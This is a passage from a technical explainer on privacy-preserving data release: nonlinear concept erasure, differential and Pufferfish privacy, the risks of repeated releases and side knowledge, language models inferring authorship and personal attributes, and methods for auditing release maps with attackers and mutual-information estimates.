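The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that the population value of HSIC is zero only if Z and C are independent. Values above zero are harder to interpret because they also depend on the scale of the data. If a map divided every reading in the example by 10 while σ stayed at 1, HSIC would fall to about 0.0005, yet an attacker would still be right 74% of the time. Obliviator rescales its releases during training so that a change of scale alone cannot alter the score.

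### How Obliviator trains its map

Earlier kernel-based erasure still lets attackers look for nonlinear patterns among the features it chooses. Obliviator instead applies the kernel test to the final released data. The resulting optimisation problem has no closed-form solution, so the method alternates between two steps.

In the first step, a small neural network learns to minimise

HSIC(Z,C) − a HSIC(Z,Y) − b HSIC(Z,X) − c HSIC(Z,Xᵢ)

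where Xᵢ is the input to the current round and a, b and c are weights. The last three terms preserve useful information. Data holders without useful labels can omit the term with Y, which Akbari and colleagues call the unsupervised version.

The second step looks for functions of Z that vary strongly with Y, X and Xᵢ but have zero sample covariance with C. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves exactly. The best functions become the input to the next round, to make the remaining useful information easier for the next network to keep. The rounds continue until test attackers perform close to the baseline.

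### Results and missing guarantees

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on language-model embeddings of short biographies, where gender was private and profession was useful, and on two sets of tweets, where the private class was a racial label based on dialect. In each test they ran ten attackers, three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy any of them reached. That accuracy was close to the baseline on all three datasets with Obliviator, but 8 to 14 percentage points above it with the best competing method.

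The variety of attackers mattered. In a simplified version with a single training step and a deeper network, the neural-network attackers performed at chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When Akbari and colleagues applied their second step, which reduces the number of dimensions, to the same releases, the neural networks became about as accurate as the support vector machine. The original releases had therefore contained the private information in a form that was hard for those networks to learn.

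Erasure lowered sentiment accuracy more when race and sentiment were associated. In a balanced sample of tweets, reducing the attacker's accuracy to 55% lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. In a sample where 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to biased estimates of HSIC in the skewed sample. But some loss is unavoidable in data with this skew. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, 80% of one racial group's tweets are happy and 20% of the other's. Any classifier that uses a release independent of race must label the same fraction of each group's tweets happy, so its accuracy is at most 70%.

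If the population HSIC is exactly zero and the kernel is characteristic, Obliviator guarantees that nobody can infer C from Z. But training only reduces a sample estimate of the HSIC, and the optimization problem is not convex. To save memory, the software also replaces the Gaussian kernel with an approximation based on a few thousand random features, which is not characteristic for continuous data because it has finitely many features. Akbari and colleagues describe a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

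### Reconstruction for someone who knows the class

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, kept HSIC for hiding the class but replaced the way Obliviator preserves information. They train an encoder that turns X into Z, and a decoder that receives both Z and the true class and tries to recover X. The loss is

E‖X − decoder(Z,C)‖² + λ HSIC(Z,C)

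Like Aranki and Bajcsy's doctor, the decoder already has the class, so Z needs to contain only the rest of the record.

A short argument shows why this is a good target. Z is a function of X, so I(X;Z) = H(Z), and for the same reason I(X;Z|C) = H(Z|C). If Z is independent of C, the two entropies are equal, and therefore

I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|C) = H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C)

The encoder cannot change H(X|C), so the release keeps the most information when H(X|Z,C) is zero, meaning the decoder can recover X exactly from Z and C. The information kept then equals H(X|C), the maximum for any perfectly private release.

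HSIC is less suitable for this purpose. Simai and colleagues prove that two releases can have the same HSIC with X but different mutual information with X, because rescaling a release changes its HSIC but not its mutual information. Maximising HSIC may therefore favour a release that suits the kernel over one that carries more information about X.

The main theorem is that exact reconstruction and independence together give perfect privacy while keeping the maximum information. The theorem assumes independence, which training does not ensure. It also assumes that each record combines its class with other content independent of the class, and that the record determines both. The class distributions can then differ only in how their values are labeled, which is the easy case for reaching the ceiling. Overlapping classes violate the assumption that a record determines its class. In the earlier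 two-class example, a weight of 80 kg could come from either class, so the encoder could not determine which mean to subtract.

The assumption is more plausible for the biographies, where an attacker could identify gender from the original embeddings 99.4% of the time. On BERT embeddings, when attackers' accuracy for gender was about 56%, the new method kept 74% accuracy for profession without using profession labels. Obliviator kept 56% without those labels and 61% with them. On the tweets, the new method matched or beat the version of Obliviator that used labels, at least when leakage was low.

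Simai and colleagues also tested what happens when the other content depends on the class. They generated artificial records from three hidden factors and made one of them increasingly predictive of the class. The attacker stayed at chance throughout. As that factor became more predictive, the released data retained less of it but kept the other two almost intact, which is how a private map should behave.

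### Does reducing dependence protect anything?

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, July 2026) challenges the use of dependence measures against a different threat, model inversion. In this attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct what the people in its training photographs look like. Several defences aim to reduce the dependence between the training images and the network's internal layers, but Torp and colleagues argue that reducing this dependence is not why the defences work.

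Torp and colleagues measured an attack's success by how often a separate network matched the reconstructed face to the right person. The rate was 88.2% against an undefended network. One of the best defences cut it to 19.0% but left HSIC almost unchanged. Another defence, BiDO, penalises HSIC directly. When they changed BiDO's settings so that HSIC fell from about 74 to below 10 in three of the four layers they measured, the attack's success rate rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

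In a second experiment, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in each photograph before training. The attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% against an undefended network of similar accuracy. The attack failed in a third experiment, in which they shuffled the names on the photographs and trained a network until it had memorised nearly all of them.

They argue that the successful defences work by making networks rely on patterns too faint for people to see, which are useless for drawing a face. A training method designed to encourage such patterns cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 6.5%, but it also made the networks easier to fool with tiny changes to an image.

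The case for minimising I(Z;C) still holds despite these results. Torp and colleagues measured the dependence between images and layers, whereas a release map aims to remove the dependence between Z and a named class. If Z is independent of C, no attack on Z alone can reveal C. Deleting pixels did not make the networks independent of those pixels, because neighbouring pixels and other photographs of the same person contain much of the same information. The attacker also knew what faces look like in general.

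The BiDO result is more relevant to someone hiding a class, because it shows that HSIC can fall substantially without any extra protection. Obliviator and Simai and colleagues' method both rely on HSIC, so a lower score with either is not proof of a smaller leak. The failed attack on the memorising network is also a warning, because that network had stored the link between nearly every photograph and its shuffled name. The attack failed because it looked for features shared by all the photographs under one name, and there were none after the shuffle.

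## Side knowledge, repeated releases and changing data

When Z is independent of C, an adversary who has only Z learns nothing about the class. But this condition, I(Z;C) = 0, covers only one release from one population. A map can meet it exactly and still reveal the class to an adversary who knows something else about the person, keeps earlier releases, or sees data from a population that has changed.

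### What side knowledge can unlock

Call the adversary's side knowledge W. Together, Z and W reveal

I(C;Z,W) = I(C;W) + I(C;Z|W)

The first term is what the adversary already knew. The second is what the release adds, and it can be as large as H(C) even when I(Z;C) is zero.

The earlier exclusive-or release revealed the class only to someone who also knew the useful label. Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz (2019) use this effect deliberately in *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy*. Their maps publish a fact about a whole set of measurements, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack, while keeping the release independent of each single measurement. That protection doesn't hold against an adversary who already knows some of the measurements.

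Expanding I(Z;C,W) in two ways shows which side knowledge is dangerous. If I(Z;C) = 0, then

I(Z;C|W) = I(Z;W|C) − I(Z;W)

so the leak is large when Z says much more about W to someone who knows the class than to someone who doesn't. Height was like this in the weight experiment, because a message gave one height to anyone who knew the category and several candidates to everyone else. The right-hand side cannot exceed H(W), so a single yes-or-no fact can unlock at most one bit. For a fair binary class, one bit is everything.

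Maps that use only X have a safeguard here. As long as their random draws are independent of W,

I(Z;C|W) ≤ I(X;C|W)

so the release never tells an adversary more than the original data would have, whatever the adversary knows. Class-dependent maps have no such safeguard, which is why the eavesdropper who could judge weight by eye did better with the transformed message than with the true reading.

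A designer who knew W could hide the class separately within each group of people who share the same W. But Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, list newspapers, medical studies and labour statistics among the sources an adversary may have, and nobody can design for every combination of such sources.

### Twenty messages from one person

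An earlier message is also side knowledge. For two releases,

I(C;Z₁,Z₂) = I(C;Z₁) + I(C;Z₂|Z₁)

and the last term can be large even if each message leaks nothing by itself.

Suppose two equally common classes have the same average weight. People's usual weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg in the first class and 20 kg in the second. Each person's weight also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The designer subtracts the average and divides by the class's overall standard deviation, which is √(10² + 1²) = 10.05 kg or √(20² + 1²) = 20.02 kg. If the weights are Gaussian, a single message follows the standard Gaussian distribution in both classes and leaks nothing about the class.

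The division also shrinks the daily variation, to about 0.10 in the first class and 0.05 in the second. An eavesdropper who keeps one patient's messages can measure this variation. With twenty messages, the natural logarithm of the measured standard deviation is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Its means for the two classes differ by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so a threshold halfway between them is about 2.1 standard deviations from each, and the eavesdropper identifies the class about 98% of the time.

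| Messages from one patient | Correct guesses from transformed messages | Correct guesses from original readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% |
| 5 | 82% | 66% |
| 10 | 92% | 66% |
| 20 | 98% | 66% |

The original readings stay at 66% because the daily variation is 1 kg in both classes. The only clue is how far the patient's usual weight is from the average, and extra readings barely improve it. From the third message on, the patient would be safer sending the original readings.

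Aranki and Bajcsy's theorem still holds, but it now has to apply to the whole list of messages, which must have the same distribution in every class. Matching the distribution of each message separately would be enough if a patient's readings were independent draws from the class's distribution, but real readings cluster around a value specific to the patient.

One fix is to encode each reading relative to a prediction from the patient's earlier readings. In this example, both classes would then send independent standard Gaussian values. A doctor who has decoded the earlier messages can make the same prediction and reverse the map. But the designer needs to know how individual weights change over time in each class, which a survey that weighs everyone once cannot show.

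Random noise also protects less over time if the device draws it afresh for each message. In the earlier example with class means of −1 and +1, noise with a standard deviation of 7.9 cut the adversary's accuracy to 55%. If a person's reading stays the same and the device adds new noise every day, averaging 62 messages reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1, and the accuracy rises to 76%. Drawing the noise once and reusing it prevents this, but only while the reading doesn't change.

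When a quantity changes over time, the designer has to consider what an adversary can infer from the whole stream of data. Liu, Kawano and Cao (2025), in *Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information*, examine room temperatures that could reveal when someone sleeps or opens a window. Their adversary knows how the temperature normally behaves. They limit pointwise maximal leakage and use that limit to derive a minimum error for a Kalman filter, the standard method of tracking a quantity from a series of noisy measurements.

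### Decoys that fail on the second release

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, construct maps that leak nothing when run once but reveal everything after a few runs. One of them works like the decoys described earlier, with one slot for each of two classes, and puts the true record in its own class's slot and a decoy in the other. If the map runs again on the same record with a different decoy, only the decoy's slot changes, so the unchanged slot must hold the true record, which reveals its class.

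If q is the probability of the most common record within its class, the expected number of runs before this happens is at most

1 + 1/(1 − q)

or about 2.1 when no record accounts for more than 10% of its class.

Naming more secrets for the map to hide doesn't prevent repeated releases from revealing them. For example, suppose three patients have independent diagnoses, each equally likely to be positive or negative. On each run, the map publishes one of two outputs with equal probability. One shows whether the second and third diagnoses each match the first, and the other shows whether the number of positive diagnoses is odd. Neither output alone reveals anything about any one patient's diagnosis, but the two together determine all three. On average, it takes three runs for both to appear.

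A patient's device could store its decoys and repeat them, but weights drift over time, so the decoys would have to drift as believably as the real weight.

### Maps fitted to a sample

A designer almost never knows the true distribution of C and X and has to estimate it from records. Diaz, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms*, ask how far the real protection can fall short of the protection calculated from the sample. Their adversary knows the true distribution but has no side knowledge. With k classes, M possible readings and n independent records, the best adversary's true accuracy differs from the calculated one by at most

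√[(2/n)(kM + ln(1/β))]

with probability at least 1 − β. The proof first shows that the accuracy cannot change by more than the total absolute difference between the two distributions. It then uses a known limit on how far a sample of n records strays from the truth.

The result holds for every map at once, so it covers a neural network that the designer chose because it looked best on that same sample. But a small margin requires a lot of data. With two classes, 50 possible readings and 95% confidence, the margin is 14 percentage points for 10,000 records and 1.4 points for a million. A grid as fine as the one in Aranki and Bajcsy's code, with 1,080 cells for each of four classes, would need about 3.5 million records to bring the margin down to five points, and they trained on 1,371. The formula gives a worst case, and the real gap is probably much smaller, but the designer can't prove that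 from the formula.

Their technique does not cover mutual information itself, for which they cite an earlier limit that shrinks a little more slowly as the sample grows. For maximal leakage, the margin is multiplied by two divided by the rarest class's share of the sample, which is about 67 when that class makes up 3% of the sample.

*Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* gives a similar result for individual releases. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* assumes that the map acts on the private variable directly and that, under the estimated frequencies, no release multiplies the probability of any class by more than F. If the true frequencies differ from the estimates by a total of β, the real factor is at most

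F / (1 − βF/2)

Suppose there are ten classes of roughly equal size and F = 2. With 99% confidence, the real factor is at most 2.36 with a sample of 1,000 people and 2.10 with 10,000. A designer who must guarantee a factor of 2 can therefore aim for slightly less than 2.

Both papers also consider maps that meet the privacy limit for every distribution near the estimate. Such maps are harder to optimise and usually less useful. *The Utility Cost of Robust Privacy Guarantees* (2018) gives an upper bound on this loss in usefulness.

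### When the population changes

The sampling results assume that new records come from the same population as the sample. If they don't, more data from the old population won't help. A small change in the population can make a perfectly private map leak, as happened in the three-value example when the condition became less common among people with high readings.

In the earlier example, the two classes have means of 60 and 90 kg and standard deviations of 10 kg. If the heavier class's mean rises to 95 kg and the designer keeps the old map, that class's messages centre on 0.5 instead of zero. An eavesdropper can then guess the class correctly 60% of the time. If both means rose by 5 kg, both classes' messages would shift equally and still reveal nothing about the class.

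Refitting the map causes a different problem. Suppose the heavier class's mean rose because new patients joined, while existing patients' weights stayed steady apart from daily variation of 1 kg. After the update, patients in the lighter class still send nearly the same number, but those in the heavier class send one about 0.5 lower. Daily variation adds only about 0.14 to the difference between two messages. An eavesdropper with one message from before the update and one from after it would identify a patient's class correctly about 96% of the time, even though each version of the map might pass every test on its own.

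### Limits that hold for every prior

Local differential privacy avoids the need to know the population. A map satisfies it at level ε if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and every release z,

p(z|x) ≤ e^ε · p(z|x′)

This condition does not involve population frequencies. By Bayes' rule, the release multiplies the adversary's odds between two inputs by p(z|x)/p(z|x′), so the odds change by a factor of at most e^ε whatever the adversary believed beforehand. The same bound holds for the odds between two classes, since p(z|c) is an average of p(z|x). If the map's random draws are independent of the adversary's side knowledge, that knowledge changes only the weights in the average.

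Warner's randomised response is the standard example of local differential privacy. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 75% and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Each answer is then 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as likely when it is true as when it is false, so ε = ln 3.

| Adversary's belief that the true answer is yes | After one "yes" | After two "yes" answers with separate random draws |
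|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 98.8% |

Two answers change the odds by at most a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, because the probabilities of independent draws multiply. The corresponding limits in ε add, so the designer has a budget to divide among releases. A map with zero mutual information has no equivalent rule, as the decoys showed.

Randomised response makes estimates less accurate. Suppose 10% of 10,000 survey participants have a diagnosis. The standard error of the estimated share is 0.3 percentage points with truthful answers and 0.9 points with randomised response at 75%. If the survey asks twenty different questions and must keep the total within ln 3, each answer can be truthful only 51.4% of the time, and the standard error rises to about 18 points. If it asks the same question twenty times under the same limit, averaging the answers still leaves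 an error of about 4 points, so it is better to use the whole privacy budget on one answer and store it.

A map can be more accurate when its designer knows how common each class is. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* derives the best map for two classes when the designer knows their frequencies only approximately. Suppose that seeing the output may not raise an adversary's probability for either class by more than a factor of 1.5. If the classes are known to be equally common, the map can report the true class 75% of the time. If the true frequencies could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, this falls to 72%. If they could be anything, the best map is randomised response, which reports the true class 60% of the time.

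### Differential privacy for a whole dataset

Ordinary differential privacy applies the same inequality to whole datasets that differ in one person's record. It suits an organisation that holds everyone's data and publishes statistics or a trained model. NIST (2025) describes it as a way to quantify the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. This risk is separate from the risk created by patterns in the population.

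*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, an article about the US Census, uses smoking to explain the difference between the two. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. They could conclude this whether or not he took part in the studies.

The same thing happens with the weight classes. A clinic could publish the average weight of each class with differential privacy, so that removing any one patient would hardly affect the averages. But anyone who sees averages of 60 and 90 kg can draw the line at 75 kg and correctly guess a patient's class from their reading 93% of the time. Differential privacy for the dataset protects the patients whose weights were averaged, but a patient who sends a reading still needs their own release map.

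Related records weaken the guarantee further. Bai and colleagues give the example of an infectious disease, where deleting one person's record leaves the records of relatives whom that person may have infected, and these give strong clues about the deleted record. Treating related records as a single unit would fix this, but the effective ε grows with the number of records in the unit, and almost anyone may be loosely related to anyone else.

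### Pufferfish privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed Pufferfish privacy for cases like these. The designer lists the pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart and the set of beliefs that an adversary might hold. A map satisfies the definition if, for every listed pair s and s′, every belief θ in the set and every release z,

p(z|s,θ) ≤ e^ε · p(z|s′,θ)

To hide a private class, the designer lists every pair of classes. With ε = 0, the condition requires perfect privacy for each belief in the set. Aranki and Bajcsy's theorem achieves this for every belief about which class a sender is in. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) notes that ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which the secrets are neighbouring datasets and the adversary may believe anything.

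Specifying which facts are secret can greatly reduce the noise needed. In *Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) pair each reading in one class with the reading at the same percentile in the other, then divide the largest distance between any pair by ε to get the scale of the Laplace noise. For the classes centred on 60 and 90 kg, every pair is 30 kg apart, so with ε = ln 3 the scale is about 27 kg and the standard deviation is about 39 kg. Local differential privacy would have to make any two weights hard to tell apart. If weights run from 40 to 150 kg, its usual rule needs a standard deviation of about 142 kg at the same ε.

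The saving depends on the list of beliefs. Suppose an adversary knows that a particular patient would weigh 50 kg in one class and 110 kg in the other. These weights are 60 kg apart, so a release can change the odds by a factor of up to 9 instead of 3.

Pufferfish limits do not automatically add up over repeated releases. The decoy map, for example, satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet repeated releases can still leak information about the class. In a single run, a map can hide the class by averaging over the many records that each class might contain. Over many runs, an adversary can identify the real record from the output frequencies, so the averaging no longer helps. Bai and colleagues prove that for the limits to add up and still hold after any later processing, the map must also satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy, which compare individual datasets. The decoy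 map cannot satisfy them because some releases are possible for one record and impossible for another.

They also show how to convert existing differentially private methods to Pufferfish privacy. In the infectious disease example, the designer estimates how many people one patient is very likely to infect, such as close family, and how much the patient can raise the risk for everyone else. These two numbers determine how small the original method's ε must be. The resulting Pufferfish limits add up across releases, as long as the estimates cover the beliefs an adversary might hold.

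### Language models as adversaries

An adversary once had to collect side knowledge about each target, but a large language model has learned much of it in training and can draw inferences from seemingly harmless details.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured such inferences on 240 artificial conversations. They took profiles from a US health survey and had one model play each person while talking to a chatbot, with instructions to treat personal information as private. A separate model then read only the conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, including age, occupation and medication. It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Longer conversations did not account for most of the exposure.

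Guessing from population frequencies alone would have produced some of those correct answers, and real people may reveal different things from a model playing a role. But the users did not intend to disclose these attributes, and removing explicit statements from the text would leave many of the clues. Images carry similar risks. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that can interpret images and found that the main risk was their ability to connect details, rather than to recognise any single one.

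A model may also work out who wrote a text, which lets the adversary use everything else it knows about that person. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

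These figures depend on how much of the author's writing was in the model's training data. Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it had rated as completely unfamiliar, so a patient who has never published anything is much safer than an academic. People who have published a lot can do little to avoid being identified, because deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models and having an AI rewrite a new text gives only partial protection.

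Removing names and other identifiers is therefore a weak defence for text. Hu, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, give the example of a 67-year-old who mentions a recent heart procedure at a particular hospital and a daily aspirin. Those details may identify one person, depending on what the reader knows. Their system rewrites such messages on the user's device before sending them to an online model. On their hardest test, repeated rewriting reduced measured leakage from 0.457 to 0.304, on a scale where 1 means an attacker recovers every sensitive detail. The system withholds messages it cannot make safe and refers them to a person. Hu and colleagues state that their mathematical bounds can prove that a text leaks but never that it is safe, so they rely on trial attacks and human review to decide what to release.

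## Testing a map before the data are released

Like Hu and colleagues' bounds, most tests of a release map can reveal a leak but cannot prove that there is none, so someone who must approve or refuse a release needs several of them. A sensible order is:

| Step | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate I(Z;C) from a sample | The map leaks, once the auditor has allowed for bias | Patterns too fine for the estimate to detect |
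| 2. Calculate a limit from the map's noise or rounding | Nothing by itself, as the limit may be loose | Side knowledge and repeated releases |
| 3. Train new attackers on released data | An adversary with similar resources can infer the class | Attackers with more data or better methods |
| 4. Give the attackers side knowledge and earlier releases | The map fails against better-informed adversaries | Knowledge that the auditor did not think of |
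| 5. Check each class and the most confident guesses | The map exposes some people, even if the average leak is low | Exposures too rare to appear in the test set |

### Estimating mutual information from counts

The simplest estimate of I(Z;C), called the plug-in estimate, divides the released values into cells, counts the records of each class in each cell, and puts the resulting shares into the formula. It is usually too high because chance differences between the classes look like leakage. In the extreme case, a cell containing one record seems to identify that person's class with certainty.

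For a map that leaks nothing, the average error with N records is roughly

bias ≈ (cells − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Suppose an auditor places the released BMIs and weights from Aranki and Bajcsy's 1,371 training records on a 20 × 20 grid. With 400 cells and four classes, the formula gives

399 × 3 / (2 × 1,371 × 0.693) ≈ 0.63 bits

if all the cells are in use. The weight category has an entropy of only about 1.4 bits, so a perfectly private map would seem to give away more than 40% of it. The formula is rough here, because there are 1,600 combinations of cell and class and fewer records than that, but the real bias would be of a similar size.

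Reducing the bias to 0.01 bits would take about 86,000 records. A coarser grid also reduces the bias, to 0.03 bits with 20 cells. But merging cells can hide a real difference between the classes, so a low estimate from a coarse grid is weak evidence of privacy.

The auditor can measure the bias by shuffling the class labels among the records and recalculating the estimate, perhaps 1,000 times. The average of the shuffled estimates is the bias for a map with no leak. If the real estimate is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the map leaks.

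All of this testing requires records that the designer did not use to choose the map. If the designer picked the map with the lowest estimated leak on the training data, that estimate may be low partly by chance.

### Lower bounds from neural networks

When each record has many measurements, a histogram needs too many cells, and researchers often use a neural network instead. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE) trains a network to give a score f(z,c) to each pair of a release and a class. For any bounded scoring rule,

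I(Z;C) ≥ average of f over real pairs − ln (average of e^f over mismatched pairs)

in nats. A mismatched pair combines one person's release with the class of someone chosen at random.

McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average. If the sample misses those pairs, the estimate can exceed the true value. They also found an error in MINE's published guarantee. The number of records it needs actually grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

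They then proved a limit on every method of this kind. Suppose that a method returns a number that is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Given N samples, with N at least 50, it will return at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, however large the true value is.

The proof replaces the real distribution with a simpler one whose samples can hardly ever be told apart from real ones. The simpler distribution keeps the most common values and replaces all the rarer ones with a fixed number of equally likely values, enough that a sample will seldom contain any of them twice. Its entropy is limited, so the method has to return a low number for it. Since samples from the two distributions look alike, the method must usually return a low number for the real one too.

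For 1,371 records, the limit is 19.4 nats, or 28 bits. A release can't leak more than 2 bits about a four-value class, so the limit doesn't affect an audit of the weight maps. It matters more for claims about usefulness, because even with a million images, no such method can guarantee that a release keeps more than about 47 bits of information about the originals.

With only a few classes, the auditor doesn't need MINE. The earlier estimate from a classifier's log-loss is also a lower bound, apart from sampling error, and the same classifier can serve as an attacker. When the mutual information is large, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This did better than the lower-bound methods in their experiments, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

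### Upper bounds from known noise

A lower bound can justify refusing a release. Approving one calls for an upper bound, such as

I(Z;C) ≤ average of log₂ [p(z|c) / q(z)]

which holds for any distribution q that the auditor chooses. The difficulty is p(z|c), which depends on everyone in the class. Software can replace it with a neural network's approximation, but the result may then fall below the true leak.

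If the map adds noise, the designer knows p(z|x) exactly and can limit I(Z;X), which is never smaller than I(Z;C). For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, added to a reading with variance V,

I(Z;C) ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ ½ log₂ (1 + V/s²)

In the earlier example with class means of −1 and +1, V is 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 7.9 therefore limits the leak to 0.023 bits, about twice the actual leak of 0.011 bits. This limit holds against any classifier, but the auditor has to know V or an upper bound on it.

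### Why a sample alone cannot certify a small leak

Suppose a map releases a random number between 0 and 1 with ten decimal places, and the tenth digit is even for one class and odd for the other. If the classes are equally common, the map leaks 1 bit, the maximum possible. A histogram with 400 cells would show the same flat distribution for both classes. Most neural networks store numbers to about seven significant digits, so the tenth digit would be lost before training began. An adversary who had read the map's code could identify the class from that digit.

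An auditor who suspected this trick could check for it, but other rules are much harder to find. The map could use a random table that assigns half of the ten billion possible numbers to each class. In a sample of 10,000 records, the chance that some number appears twice is about 0.5%. Without a repeat, the classes look like coin tosses, as they would under a perfectly private map. Any test that reliably passes the private map will therefore nearly always pass this one too.

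The auditor has to assume or enforce some property of the release. Known noise is one option. Another is to round Z to a few possible values, which leaves no room for such a code. Diaz and colleagues' margin then applies to the released values. With 20 possible values and four classes, measuring the best adversary's accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 66,000 records.

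### Setting up the attackers

The auditor should freeze the map, including its rounding and any other processing, before training any attacker. The records should come from three separate groups of people: one for fitting the map, one for training the attackers and one for testing them. If the same people appear in more than one group, the results may not apply to new people.

Testing with one type of attacker is not enough, because in Akbari and colleagues' tests a support vector machine could infer the private class from a release on which several neural networks had failed. A reasonable set would include logistic regression, decision trees, a support vector machine, a neural network and any attack that the map's design suggests, such as decoding a message with every class's rule. Running the same attackers on the original data and on a release with a planted leak shows whether they can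 learn at all.

The number of labelled examples can decide the result. Suppose that a release contains 768 independent measurements with a variance of 1, and that the two classes differ very slightly in each of them. Together, these differences would let an ideal attacker guess the class correctly 84% of the time. An attacker who has to estimate the differences from n labelled records is right about Φ(1/√(1 + 768/n)) of the time:

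| Labelled records | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 30 | 58% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| Unlimited | 84% |

An auditor with 100 records would see a modest leak where a company with many more would find a serious one. Plotting the attacker's accuracy against the number of records can reveal this problem, because a curve that is still rising at the end means the test has not reached the attacker's maximum accuracy. The adversary may also have more data than the designer. When Chen and colleagues trained generative adversarial privacy on half of the Motion Sense training data and gave the attacker all of it, the attacker picked the right person out of 24 in 51.7% of cases, up from 48.1%.

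The auditor's computing power similarly affects the test's result. In Quirke and Belrose's experiment, one network's errors fell sharply only after about 16 passes through the data, so an auditor who stopped after ten would have reported that the class was hard to learn.

The auditor should then repeat the attacks, giving the attacker whatever else an adversary is likely to know, such as a patient's height or earlier messages. If the recipient will learn the useful label, one of these attacks should test how well the attacker can tell the private classes apart among people with the same useful label.

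### Reporting the results

An attacker's accuracy means little without a baseline, which should usually be the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. With four weight categories, a uniform guess is right 25% of the time, while always guessing "healthy weight" is right 64% of the time. An attacker who is right 60% of the time would seem to have learned a lot from the release when compared with the uniform guess, but would still do worse than always guessing "healthy weight". The report should also include log-loss, because it reflects changes in the attacker's confidence as well.

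The attacker and the baseline guess should be tested on the same people, which makes a small difference easier to measure. With this comparison, the attacker's gain of 2.0 percentage points in Aranki and Bajcsy's test has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 3.2, so it is small but probably real. Results for each class are also essential, because the average gain did not show how easily the attacker recognised underweight people.

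Checking the attacker's most confident guesses can reveal a leak that is too small to detect in overall accuracy. For example, the erasure release described earlier shows the class of 1% of people and a blank for everyone else. In a test of 2,000 records, this raises accuracy by about half a point, well within sampling error. But the attacker correctly identifies the class of all the roughly 20 records that show it, which would happen by guessing about one time in a million. The auditor should decide in advance how many of the top guesses to count.

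If no such exposure appears among 2,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, which would be 1,500 people in a release covering a million.

Confidence intervals should also reflect the number of people, which may be much smaller than the number of recordings. Thousands of short recordings from 24 people provide little evidence of how well an attacker can infer gender in general. If the attacker is either right on all of a person's recordings or wrong on all of them, the 95% interval is about 20 percentage points either side of the estimate.

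### The evaluation of CLOAK

*CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025) rewrites sensor recordings with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. The model steers each new recording towards the person's activity and away from their true private class. It needs that class as an input, so the map is class-dependent, and a retrained attacker might detect the steering.

In the main results, however, the attackers had trained only on original recordings. Yang and Ardakanian assume that the adversary does not know whether someone has altered the data. Results for MaSS, an older method, suggest how much training on altered data can matter. On a set of spoken digits, their attacker's accuracy at identifying gender after MaSS was within 6.1 percentage points of 50%. Chen and colleagues trained an attacker on MaSS's output for the same collection of recordings, and it identified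 gender about 97.5% of the time. The two teams may have used different settings, but probably not different enough to explain the gap.

The main results also use a uniform guess as the baseline. CLOAK's attacker was right about gender roughly half the time on the spoken digits, which the paper counts as almost no privacy loss. But 80% of the recordings come from one gender, so always guessing that gender would have been much more accurate. The changes to the recordings probably caused the attacker's errors, but its low accuracy doesn't show that the altered recordings contain no information about gender.

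For accent, the same baseline makes CLOAK look worse than it is. The attacker was right 54% of the time, and a uniform guess among 16 accents is right 6% of the time, so the measured privacy loss is 47 points. But always naming the most common accent would be right 68% of the time, more often than the attacker. Yang and Ardakanian acknowledge this and explain that the attacker assigned most recordings to the dominant accent.

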